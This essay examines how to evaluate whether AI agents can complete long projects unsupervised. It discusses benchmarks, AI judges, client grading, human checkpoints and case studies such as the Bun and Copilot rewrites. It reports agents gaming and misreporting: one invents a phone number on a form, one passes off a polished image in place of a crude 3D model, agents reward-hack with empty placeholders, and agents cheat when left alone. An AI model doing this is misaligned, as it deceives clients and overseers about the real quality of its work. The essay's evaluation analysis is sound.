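In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Scale Labs' public leaderboard *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* cover the months between.

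| Date | Agent's model or product | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the early rise came from better working conditions. In the original test, the computer-use setup stopped by default after an hour. By July, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip when they needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client, sending the work back for revision until it accepted the result or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that these reviews improved results because agents tend to overrate their own work.

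Better conditions can't explain all of the rise in scores. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the team added software and extended the time limit. In July, three models with similar tools scored between 6.3% and 15.8%, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50. By November, an agent could match the professional on about two projects in five.

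The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took humans longer. Agents still could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. On METR's software tasks, by contrast, success falls steadily as tasks get longer.

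If the pattern also holds for projects of 40 hours or more, Fable 5 would have succeeded on about seven of the 43 or so long projects, and Fable 5.2 on about 18. That would be good evidence for feasibility, since many of these jobs have no automatic test and leave choices to the worker, but agents would still fail at more than half of them. Both figures assume that long projects pass at the average rate, and with so few of them, the true rate could be quite different. Brand and Burnham suggest that the public projects take so long because multimedia work has many fiddly details, which may burden an agent less than a person.

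#### Could an AI do the grading?

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built an AI judge that opened the files in real applications, inspected them as a client would and decided whether to accept the work. The team tuned the judge to match the human pass rate of 3.3% on four earlier agents, then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Human graders | AI judge |
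|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress. But it greatly overestimated how much of the work a client would accept. The team thinks this is because judging the work requires the same skill with professional software that agents lack when doing it. In the apartment project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. Anyone who opened the 3D model could see the deception, but a judge that can't operate the software reliably is likely to miss it.

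A company that used such a judge to demonstrate week-long projects could easily report a success rate two or three times too high. The error would be hard to detect, because the judge had looked accurate on the older models.

#### What a stand-in can't tell

RLI graders have up to about 20 minutes for each comparison, and in the original study they averaged 11.4 minutes. That was enough when most AI work had glaring errors, but may not be enough to find a subtle mistake in a week's work. Graders also don't have to use the result, so someone who spends 15 minutes with an architect's plan won't discover that the builders can't follow it.

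Unlike a real client, the graders can also see a finished professional version. This shows them what good work looks like, but it may set too high a standard. A shop owner with one booking system would ask only whether it works, since they have no other to compare it with. Brand and Burnham also question whether expert graders in GDPval and the RLI think like customers with money at stake or judge by superficial features.

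### Clients who use the work

A real client can judge things that no brief describes. The bicycle shop's owner knows that brake repairs take longer in spring, that one mechanic doesn't work on Wednesdays, and that nobody at the counter will click through five screens while a customer waits. The owner will notice if the system gets these wrong, but an expert might still think it excellent.

The closest published example may be Epoch AI's test of agents on its own work, because Epoch knows what it needs and already has people doing these jobs. Epoch gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye judged the results by the standards they expect of their colleagues (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

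That figure is the share of Epoch's grading criteria that the models met, not the share of jobs they finished to Epoch's satisfaction. A research article that meets two thirds of the criteria may still need a person to rewrite it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

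Fable 5.2 thus matched a professional on 41.3% of RLI projects but fell short of an employee at Epoch. These results are compatible because the work differs, and because an employee has to do many kinds of task well, while a freelancer needs to succeed only at the one the client bought. Eleven tasks at one organisation are also too few to generalise much about clients. Still, an organisation that knows its own work well may notice failings that an outside grader would miss.

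Even Epoch wasn't a paying customer. In the RLI, real clients had paid for most of the human work, but only graders evaluated the agents' versions. Official approval isn't a good substitute for a client either. In Kapoor and colleagues' experiment, Apple approved the app even though the agent had invented a phone number for the review.

Clients also miss faults. The shop owner probably can't tell whether the system stores customers' details securely, or whether another developer could maintain it. The maintainers in METR's study were unusual because they both used the code and were experts in it. For most projects, a demonstration would need the client to say whether the work is useful, and an expert to look for faults the client can't see.

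### Can clients be trusted?

Some people would object to relying on clients at all. Clients accept bad work because they are busy or don't understand it, and reject good work because they have changed their minds. If so, an acceptance rate might depend as much on the clients as on the agent.

One remedy is to mix in work by human freelancers. Suppose that a share q of the deliveries is truly good, and that clients accept good work with probability b and bad work with probability a:

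acceptance rate = q · b + (1 − q) · a

If the same clients judge agents and people by the same standards, the difference between the two acceptance rates is:

(q_human − q_agent) · (b − a)

As long as clients accept good work more often than bad, their mistakes shrink the measured gap between freelancers and agents but don't reverse it. For example, if clients accept 90% of good work and 30% of bad work, freelancers whose work is good 90% of the time would have 84% of it accepted, and an agent whose work is good half the time would have 60% accepted. The measured gap would be 24 points instead of the true 40.

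The human deliveries would also show what a good score is. In the RLI, the agent's work is compared with work that a professional has already delivered successfully, so nobody knows how often a second freelancer would match that work. A score of 41.3% is fairly close to human performance if a second freelancer would match it only 60% of the time, but far below it if the figure is 95%.

#### Hiding who did the work

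The calculation is wrong if clients judge agents and people by different standards. Suppose that clients who know an agent did the work are stricter, accepting 70% of good work and 10% of bad. They would then accept 40% of the work from the agent in the example instead of 60%, although its work hadn't changed. Clients could also be too lenient, perhaps because they are impressed that the work arrived overnight.

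RLI graders know which work is the AI's, and their training covers mistakes that AI often makes, such as unreadable text in images. This helps them find real faults, but it could also make them more suspicious of the agent than of a person. The published scores don't show the size or even the direction of this effect.

The obvious solution is blind delivery, in which clients agree in advance not to be told who will do their project. An intermediary would pass on the brief, remove names from the files, and hold back the agent's work until a person could plausibly have finished it. A freelancer might ask questions during a week-long job, so the test would have to let both the freelancer and the agent send messages through the same channel, or let neither send any.

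Writing style can still reveal the author, as GDPval showed. GDPval left the style alone to avoid altering the work, and the same rule makes sense here, because an intermediary who tidied up the agent's prose would be helping it. It is better to ask each client at the end to guess who did the job. If the guesses are no better than chance, knowledge of the author probably didn't affect the decision. If they are much better, the results should come with a warning that it may have.

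Even blind delivery can be unfair, because an agent's bad work may be harder to recognise than a person's. A freelancer who can't build a 3D model will probably deliver something that looks wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture. In the formula, a would then be higher for agents than for people, and the acceptance rate would overstate the quality of the agent's work. The client's expert adviser would need to open the files and check for work that only looks right, also without knowing who had done it.

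#### Giving clients a reason to care

The client should need the work and have money at stake, because a client who loses nothing by accepting bad work has little reason to examine it. If researchers pay for a shop's booking system and the shop never uses it, the owner is just another grader.

But letting clients refuse payment creates the opposite temptation, to reject good work and use it anyway. One solution is to give each client a budget equal to the project's price. Clients who accept the work pay for it and may use it, while those who reject it keep the money but must return the work. The shop owner would then accept the system only if it was worth more to them than its price.

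An owner with an urgent deadline may still accept a poor system because there is no time to commission another. But this can also happen when the worker is human, and the mixed-in freelancers would show how often it does.

#### Defects that appear later

Acceptance on the day of delivery may come too early to catch some faults. The booking system might work until the first busy Saturday, the first refund, or the night the clocks change. Documentation, one of the things missing from the code METR reviewed, matters most when someone has to change the system months later. The RLI excludes work that takes time to evaluate, so it doesn't measure how often agents' work goes wrong in use.

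A demonstration should therefore include a follow-up period, with its length based on how soon defects tend to appear. If serious defects took an average of 60 days to surface, and each undiscovered defect had the same chance of surfacing every day, then a 30-day follow-up would catch 39% of them, 90 days would catch 78%, and 180 days would catch 95%. For the bicycle shop, it would also make sense for the follow-up to include an event such as the start of the busy season.

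The freelancers' work needs the same follow-up, because software written by people also breaks. The client could hold back part of the payment until the follow-up period ends, which would give the client a reason to report problems. The researchers should also keep an untouched copy of what the worker delivered. Otherwise, if someone else edits the code after delivery, nobody will be able to tell who caused a later fault.

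Agents are improving so quickly that results can be dated by the time a follow-up ends. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the tested agent would be most of a doubling behind the newest ones after a 90-day follow-up. It would be sensible to publish the acceptance rate at delivery immediately and a second rate after the follow-up. If the two rates stay close for several generations of agents, later tests could use a shorter follow-up.

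## What counts as unsupervised, and why do human checkpoints disqualify a run?

The owner of the bicycle shop could accept the booking system, and still be happy with it a year later, without knowing how much help the agent had. An engineer might have looked in every evening, noticed on Tuesday that the system was storing appointments in the wrong time zone, and told the agent to fix it. That run wouldn't show that an agent can do the project unsupervised, whereas a run in which nobody touched the project after Monday morning would, even if the finished systems were identical.

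Human involvement varies widely across published runs. Kapoor and colleagues list the human role in ten evaluations from February 2025 to March 2026. In five, people only set things up. In two they monitored the agent, in two they collaborated with it, and in one the role varied. These labels are broad, and "monitoring" could cover anything from glancing at a dashboard to steering the work.

### Which kinds of help are compatible

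The test should ban interventions, meaning human acts that change what the agent does or delivers, if they supply work or judgement the project was meant to test. Banning every intervention would be simple but too strict, since an agent would then fail because of a power cut or because a bank requires a person to approve a login.

It helps to ask whether a stranger who knew nothing about the project could have done what the human did. A stranger could restart a computer or tap "approve" on a phone when the agent asks, but would not have noticed the wrong time zone.

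| What a person does | Compatible with "unsupervised"? |
|---|---|
| Writes the brief | Yes, if it is finished before the run starts |
| Sets up accounts and equipment | Yes, if any contractor would get the same |
| Takes a step that the law or a platform reserves for people | Yes, if the agent prepares everything else |
| Repairs crashed infrastructure | Yes, if the agent didn't cause the crash and the repair only restores what was there |
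| Answers the agent's questions | Only with answers a client would give any contractor |
| Corrects the plan or the work | No |
| Chooses among several outputs | No |
| Accepts or rejects the final delivery | Yes, if the decision ends the run |

Even human involvement that is compatible with an unsupervised run can hide a correction. Suppose the agent gets the time zone wrong, and the company abandons the run, adds a line about time zones to the brief and starts again. Nobody intervened in the second run, but a person had found the mistake. Practice runs are useful for exposing faults in the equipment, but they should use a different project or stop before the work being tested. Anyone reporting a result should also publish the brief and say how many earlier runs shaped it.

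Crashes cause a similar problem. If a data centre loses power, the need to restart the machine isn't evidence about the agent's ability. But if the machine stops because the agent filled the disk with its own log files, a person who clears the disk has solved a problem that the agent created. In a fair test, someone with no stake in the result would decide whether the agent caused the crash. Where the cause is unclear, the evaluators can report the result under both interpretations.

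Final acceptance is part of every project, so it can't count as supervision. A checkpoint is a planned point where a person reviews the work and may correct it before the agent continues. If the client rejects the agent's booking system, explains what is wrong and gets a better version two days later, the first delivery has become a checkpoint. That delivery should count as a failure, even if the second is excellent.

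Help from other AI systems doesn't count against a run. The second agent that played the client in the July tests on the Remote Labor Index was part of the scaffold, and anyone who bought the system would get it too. A person may also watch the run, as long as they don't intervene. They may stop it, for instance if the agent is about to email every customer in the shop's records, but the run then counts as a failure.

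### When the agent has a question

Answering an agent's questions is the hardest case, because good contractors ask questions too. A freelancer building the booking system would probably ask whether the shop takes deposits and which mechanic works on Saturdays. A stranger couldn't answer, so the test suggested above would disallow the answers, yet nobody would say the freelancer had needed supervision.

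A ban on questions would also reward guessing. The Remote Labor Index avoids the issue by leaving out projects that require conversation with the client, but a week-long project with a real client will often require some. If any answer were allowed, though, an engineer could steer the whole project through answers. For example, an engineer who answers "Is this the right way to store appointments?" with "Check the time zones" is correcting the agent's work.

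The remedy is to allow only answers that a client would give any contractor. The owner can share business facts and preferences that only they know, such as that a brake repair takes 45 minutes, that the shop wants a £10 deposit, or that they prefer the blue version. The owner can't say how to design the database, because the shop is paying someone else to know that. If the agent asks whether its half-finished work is correct, the owner should reply that they will look at it on delivery.

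This rule is easier to apply if, before the run, the client writes down the facts and preferences they are likely to be asked about. The client can answer questions that go beyond the list, but those answers go into the record, and any freelancer doing the same project gets the same answers if they ask. Ideally, the client wouldn't know whether a question came from an agent or a person. The client also shouldn't volunteer anything, since one well-timed hint can help more than many answers.

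Freelancers also provide a standard for how many questions are reasonable. If they ask about five and the agent asks sixty, the client is making many of the decisions, even if each answer is innocent. But agents shouldn't be scored only on how few questions they ask, because an agent can ask fewer by making up the answers.

### How an agent published an app

This happened in CRUX #1, published in May 2026, an experiment in which Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is a project to run open-world evaluations regularly.

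Kapoor and colleagues describe four typical features of such evaluations, and no single one is decisive. The evaluations use a few long, real tasks and take place in a live setting, with real users, services or platforms. People read the agent's logs closely, and they may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

Letting people step in fits awkwardly with a test of unsupervised work. An open-world evaluation aims to find the most an agent can do, so it makes sense to help it past a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. But if people help too freely, readers can't tell what the agent did by itself. CRUX #1 allows people to step in on incidental obstacles but requires them to record exactly when, why and how. The team also separated unavoidable interventions from those that exposed a limitation of the agent.

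#### The set-up

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. The team gave it a virtual Mac with broad permissions, plus email, Apple developer, and GitHub accounts. The setup took about eight hours of human work. Two practice runs exposed faults in the scaffold, and both stopped before the agent submitted anything to Apple.

The team asked for a simple app because they wanted to test whether an agent could handle the bureaucracy of publishing it: signing certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance questionnaires, and Apple's review. The agent succeeded if the app appeared in the store. It could ask for help, and the team checked on it every day in case it had silently stalled.

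They also told the agent that this was an evaluation, that they would judge it on avoidable human help, and that it could freely hand over steps such as CAPTCHAs. They thought it might otherwise avoid asking for help even when asking was appropriate.

#### Five interventions

The agent built and submitted the app, and Apple approved it. People intervened five times, including four times for reasons outside the agent's control. They had to restart the scaffold after a crash, approve the public release, and handle security dialogs, such as two-factor login, in which Apple blocks simulated clicks.

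The fifth was avoidable. While waiting for Apple's decision, the agent couldn't find the login details the team had given it earlier, and it asked for help. A team member suggested reusing those details and completing the two-factor check. The agent searched its records, found a key that lets software connect to Apple's system without a login, and went back to monitoring the review. Kapoor and colleagues blame the agent's memory, because it could log in but had lost track of the credentials it had.

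The rules in the table allow the release and the security dialogs in an unsupervised run. They also allow the restart if the agent didn't cause the crash. Kapoor and colleagues treated the crash as an infrastructure failure but acknowledge that this was a judgement call, and they found that other evaluators rarely explain such decisions.

The lost login is a less clear case. A freelancer who lost a password would ask for it again, and most clients would resend it. A rule that allows whatever a client would tell any contractor could therefore excuse the one intervention that the team counted against the agent. But the suggestion about how to proceed goes a little further than resending a password, so a strict judge could reasonably agree with the team.

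#### The problem nobody intervened in

When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one, using a number reserved for fiction. It could have asked for help, as it had with the login. Nobody noticed until the team read the logs. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that telling the agent it would lose marks for avoidable help may have encouraged it to invent the number.

An evaluation should count invented facts as defects in the delivered work, and not reward the agent for having needed no help. If it counts interventions, an agent that makes up a phone number looks better than one that asks for a lost login, because no person was involved. The made-up number is clearly worse for the client. A shop owner can answer a request for a password in a minute, but an invented VAT number could cause trouble for months.

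The app's sound switch did nothing, and its screenshot in the store had formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway and raised no serious objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would have handled a rejection.

CRUX #1 is thus good evidence that an agent can get a simple app through a real approval process with very little help. It doesn't meet the standard for a week-long project, because the breathing app would probably take a skilled developer much less than a week. Its records are more valuable here than its result, because readers can look at each intervention, disagree with how the team classified it, and reach their own conclusion.

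### How much a checkpoint adds

A simple calculation shows that even a little help, such as one avoidable intervention, can account for most of a project's success.

Suppose the booking system has ten stages, every stage must be right, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If nobody checks the work, the chance that the whole project succeeds is:

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

Now suppose a person reviews each stage, catches every failure, and lets the agent try that stage once more. A stage then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, so the chance of success is:

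(1 − 0.1²)^10 = 0.99^10 ≈ 90%

The agent is no better than before. It still gets one stage in ten wrong at the first attempt, so the person sends work back only about once per project on average. A company could truthfully report that its agent needed "only one correction" in a week's work, even though the same agent would fail two times in three if left alone.

If the agent did every stage twice and always kept the second version, the project would still succeed 35% of the time. The improvement comes from someone recognizing bad work and asking for a second attempt, and that judgment is a large part of what a client hires a professional for.

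Real reviewers miss things, and a second attempt may not go as well as the first. If the reviewer catches a share c of the failures and a retry succeeds with probability r, the chance of getting a stage right is:

p + (1 − p) · c · r

Here p is the agent's success rate at the first attempt. With p at 90%, ten stages give:

| Failures caught (c) | Success rate of a retry (r) | Whole project succeeds |
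|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% |
| Half | 90% | 57% |
| All | 50% | 60% |
| All | 90% | 90% |

The third row is probably more realistic than the fourth. On METR's tasks, agents tend to either always succeed or always fail at a given task, so an agent that has just failed at a stage is more likely than usual to fail at it again. A reviewer would then have to explain what went wrong, and so would be helping to fix the error as well as spotting it.

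When a person chooses among an agent's outputs, that choice is a human checkpoint at the end of the project. If an agent has a 35% chance of success on each of four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 82%. This figure, called pass@4, is a fair measure of what the agent can produce. But if a person has to pick out the successful attempt, the result no longer shows what a client would get by handing over the project and leaving the agent to finish it. Running one attempt, or letting the agent choose which one to deliver, avoids the problem.

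The reviewer can be a second agent. If it caught 87% of the failures and raised no false alarms, and if retries worked 90% of the time, the project would succeed 80% of the time without human involvement. Automated checkpoints are therefore a good way to build an unsupervised system. A run with human checkpoints doesn't show whether software could have caught the same errors, which is much of what the demonstration is meant to test.

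### Do mistakes in one stage affect the next?

The calculation assumes that the agent has a 90% chance of getting each stage right, whatever it did before. In a real project, the agent has to build on its own earlier work, which may be untidy even where it is correct, and keep track of a growing record of messages and results. On the other hand, it may notice on Thursday a mistake it made on Monday and fix it.

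Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to measure the combined effect. An evaluator first runs the agent on each stage separately, starting from a correct version of everything that came before, and multiplies the success rates together. This gives the success rate to expect if length does nothing except add more chances to fail. The evaluator then runs the whole task from start to finish and compares:

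horizon residual = ln(expected success rate / actual success rate)

In their example, a job has four repairs, each with an 80% success rate, so the expected rate for the whole job is 0.8^4, or 41%. If the agent actually completes the job 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.4, meaning it succeeds about a quarter as often as expected. A residual of zero would mean the agent succeeds as often as expected, and a negative residual would mean it succeeds more often.

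None of the studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed makes the full comparison, but two come close. One of them, ChainSWE, has 100 chains of about three software bugs each. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of the 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from the correct version, so nearly half of these failures seem to have come from the agent's earlier changes rather than the bug itself.

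The other study, SWE-Milestone, has 98 milestones from seven software projects. Agents scored about 80% or more when they tried each milestone separately, but the best score was 38% when they worked through the milestones in order on the same code. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one agent fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Attributing the whole drop to the agent's history would overstate its effect, because a milestone that depends on four earlier ones would often fail in sequence even if that history did no harm. Nobody has multiplied the separate scores along each chain to estimate how much of the drop this explains.

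If later stages do get harder, human checkpoints help even more than in the simple calculation. Suppose the agent's success rate starts at 90% and falls by one point per stage, to 81% at the tenth. Without review, the project succeeds 21% of the time. With perfect review and one retry per stage, it succeeds 80% of the time. A reviewer who also tidied up the work before the next stage could keep every stage at 90%. This is the same kind of help that ChainSWE gives the agent by supplying the correct code.

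In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gradually lengthened tasks of the same kind, either by inserting extra steps or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs across websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success fell slowly at first and then collapsed. If every stage had the same chance of failure, the largest drop would have come at the beginning, so either the added stages were harder or the agents were struggling with the length itself.

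Length seems to have been at least part of the reason the runs failed. Some agents forgot instructions they still had access to. One that was shopping for new goods set the right filter at the start, then added a refurbished item to the basket many pages later. Another was told never to touch the payments data and later proposed a change to it. Agents also planned badly and built on steps that had silently failed. Wang and colleagues argue that larger models alone probably won't fix this, and recommend better planning and memory, along with checks while the agent is working.

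Rapid progress in AI weakens both pieces of evidence. Wang and colleagues plotted success against task length for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are far behind today's best agents. The collapse may now come at much greater lengths, or not at all in some kinds of work.

Other evidence points the other way. Agents on EdgeBench did better in one continuous run than when they restarted from scratch, and success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Peng and colleagues point out that a whole run can beat the prediction because the agent gets feedback, adapts, and recovers from mistakes that a stage-by-stage test would mark as failures. The 35% is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody can yet predict from shorter tests how an agent will perform over an unreviewed week, so an evaluator who wants to know will have to leave the agent alone for the whole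 project.

### What the engineers did in two large rewrites

In 2026 engineers used agents to produce software that would have taken people years to write. These projects are sometimes cited as proof that agents can already work alone for weeks, so what the people did during them matters.

#### Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. It had about 535,000 lines of code in a language called Zig, and memory errors kept causing crashes. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many such errors. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for the move.

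Bun's rewrite in Rust took 11 days in May, with about 64 agents working at once at the busiest times. Each group had one agent that wrote code, two that looked for reasons it was wrong, and another that applied the fixes. By the end, Bun's entire test suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026).

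Sumner was closely involved throughout:

| What Sumner did | Kind of involvement | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| Spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust | Brief | Yes |
| Tried the method on three of the 1,448 files | Practice run | Yes, if disclosed |
| Changed the instructions when agents began undoing each other's work, two minutes into the full run | Correction | No |
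| Added a rule when agents replaced code that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders | Correction | No |
| Read the agents' output for most of the 11 days and had Claude change the process when something looked wrong | Checkpoints and correction | No |
| Checked that the tests were really running, tried the program by hand and merged the code | Final acceptance | Yes |

The placeholders are the most revealing case because the agents were told to make every part of the program compile, and empty placeholders compile. The agents were reward hacking, meaning they met the target without doing the job. According to Sumner, this stopped a few hours after one change to the instructions, which told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

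Without that change, the other agents might have caught the placeholders later, when the tests failed. Sumner sensibly didn't wait to find out, so we don't know whether the agents would have finished in 11 days on their own, taken longer, or never finished.

Agents did do parts of the work without anyone watching. Gergely's newsletter article *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, based partly on a meeting with Sumner, describes agents fixing compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while the team slept. There were about 16,000 errors. At one minute each, a person would need more than six working weeks to fix them, although one fix often removes many errors. The agents probably did more than a week of human labour, much of it unsupervised. But a compiler reports exactly what is still wrong, so this part of the job left the agents few choices and is closer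 to METR's tasks than to the bicycle shop's project.

The whole port had a similar advantage, because the old program defined what the new one should do and a test suite with more than a million checks could compare them. Gergely thinks others could repeat it with an engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely strong set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily. The tests still missed some faults that the rewrite introduced. Sumner reports 19 known ones, all since fixed.

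#### GitHub's Copilot

GitHub, which sells a coding assistant called Copilot, moved the software that runs Copilot's agent from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that the result was 800,000 lines of production code, and that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. Headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI use, as Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*.

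The Copilot rewrite took about 14 and a half weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The engineers replaced the old code piece by piece in 128 pull requests, which are batches of proposed changes to a program. They kept releasing new versions of Copilot throughout, and they combined automated tests with human review. A reader could easily miss this human involvement and assume that one person gave the order and agents did the rest.

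That comes to about nine batches a week, and in each one a person could catch a mistake before the next piece depended on it. Even an agent with a 99% chance of getting each batch right without review would have only a 28% chance of getting all 128 right. Tests or user complaints would have exposed some errors later, so an unreviewed rewrite wouldn't necessarily have failed the other 72% of the time. But GitHub's rewrite could have succeeded with review even if the agent couldn't have done the whole job alone.

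Willison (2026) quotes another developer's account of using agents to translate part of Ladybird, a web browser, into about 25,000 lines of Rust. The work took two weeks instead of several months, and the developer called it "human-directed, not autonomous code generation". The developer decided what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

### Why not count supervised work?

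Someone running a business might find this requirement fussy. Bun works better than before, and work that would have taken three engineers a year cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. If the work also needed an engineer's attention, the business can assign an engineer to it.

Supervision can also take little time relative to the work. Three engineers working for a year would put in about 6,000 hours. If Sumner worked 12 hours a day for 11 days, he spent 132 hours, or one hour of supervision for every 45 hours of labour replaced. At that rate, a week-long project would need less than an hour of a person's time, which for most companies would cost barely more than no supervision at all.

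Few companies let even people work for a week without review. Programmers read each other's code, architects show clients a sketch before drawing the plans, and a shop owner would probably ask to see the booking system midweek. It therefore seems unfair to require an agent to work unchecked for that long. Frequent checks are also prudent when agents invent phone numbers. Nicholson (2025), in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, describes OpenAI's engineers using agents for planning, design and debugging while people remain accountable for every line they release.

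These are good reasons to use agents with supervision, and a demonstration of supervised work can be well worth publishing. It could compare agents and freelancers fairly by giving both the same reviews on the same days. It should also report how many hours the reviewers spent and how much they knew, since a bicycle shop owner who can't read code couldn't have supplied the corrections that Sumner, the creator of Bun, did.

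Whether agents can work unsupervised matters separately, partly because needing supervision limits how widely they can be used. If an expert has to check on them now and then, the people who can use them for week-long projects are mostly those who could have done the work themselves or who employ someone who could. Those users can also run only as many projects at once as they can watch.

The comparison with human employees is also imperfect, because there is much more evidence that people can work without review than that agents can. A company reviews a good employee's work every few days partly out of habit, and when the reviewer is ill or busy, the employee often finishes the project anyway. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 35% of its four-to-eight-hour jobs in October without intervention. This is one of the few such figures, and those jobs last at most a fifth of a working week.

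A long run doesn't by itself show that an agent can complete a project unsupervised. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes single Codex runs that regularly last more than six hours, often while people are asleep. At five times human speed, six hours would cover about 30 hours of human work, which is close to a working week. But the length of a run shows only how long people left the agent alone, not whether they had to correct the result afterwards.

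Human guidance can also change the result. In one experiment that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, researchers asked two coding agents to train an AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents cheated and produced something that only appeared to meet the goal. With a person guiding it, one of the agents, Claude Code, trained a model that could handle calculations that were not in its training data. Someone who saw only the guided run could not have known that the agent would cheat when left alone.

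A company can test for this while keeping its checkpoints. At the end of each stage, reviewers would examine a copy of the work and write down what they would have corrected, without telling the agent. If the agent later fixed most of the errors on their list, most of the corrections would have been unnecessary. Any errors still there at delivery would show what the supervision had been contributing. For the bicycle shop, the reviewer would write "wrong time zone" on Tuesday and check on Friday whether the agent had noticed.

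Silent checkpoints take as much work as ordinary ones, and reviewers must be willing to let the agent spend days building on a mistake they have already seen. If the mistake could do real harm, they can stop the run and count it as a failure. This way, checkpoints still protect against harm, but the agent gets no credit for the reviewers' judgement.

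## How should the projects be chosen?

If a company tries its agent at many bicycle shops and writes up only the one with the happiest owner, it could mislead people about how the agent would do at the next shop, even if the agent worked unsupervised for the whole project and the owner approved the result.

### Selection effects

Imagine two agents, one that succeeds on 90% of such projects and one that succeeds on 5%. Each tries fifty. The first is practically certain to produce a success that its company can publish. For the second, the chance of at least one success is:

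1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

A single published success is therefore almost no evidence of which of the two agents produced it, because it raises the odds in favour of the better agent by a factor of only about 1.1. If the company had named one project in advance, a success on it would have raised those odds by a factor of 18 (90% divided by 5%).

Even an honest company can select favorable results, because each choice about how to run or score a project gives the agent another chance to look good. The company might run the same project several times, try three scaffolds, or reword the brief until the agent understands it. It might also decide after the run whether "success" meant that the owner accepted the system or that the system passed its tests.

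The choice of problem matters as much as the number of attempts. When AI systems began solving problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* noted that the results were difficult to put in context because it was unclear whether the problems were significant or how hard people had tried to solve them.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

Recent results from OpenAI show why it matters to know the number of attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no information on how many problems the company had tried without success. Later that month, *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%.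 A reader replied with another rumour, that OpenAI had plenty of unreleased results, which would make the rate higher. Neither rumour has been confirmed.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model that it had not released. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, they fall into 372 families of results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on:

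372 / 4,000 ≈ 9%

Nine per cent is an extraordinary score on open research problems. Because the number of problems attempted is known, a mathematician with a similar problem can judge roughly what to expect from the same model, which wasn't possible from the ten results in August. OpenAI could have published the 372 results alone, but its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists statistics on attempted problems among the details released for transparency.

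The rate also depends on what counts as success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, broke the results down a few days after the release. Their percentages give these approximate counts:

| What counts as success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete computer-checked proof | 156 | 3.9% |

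All three rates are defensible, and a company free to choose afterwards would naturally choose the first. A result without a computer-checked proof isn't necessarily wrong, but by then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers, and 14 others had needed repairs.

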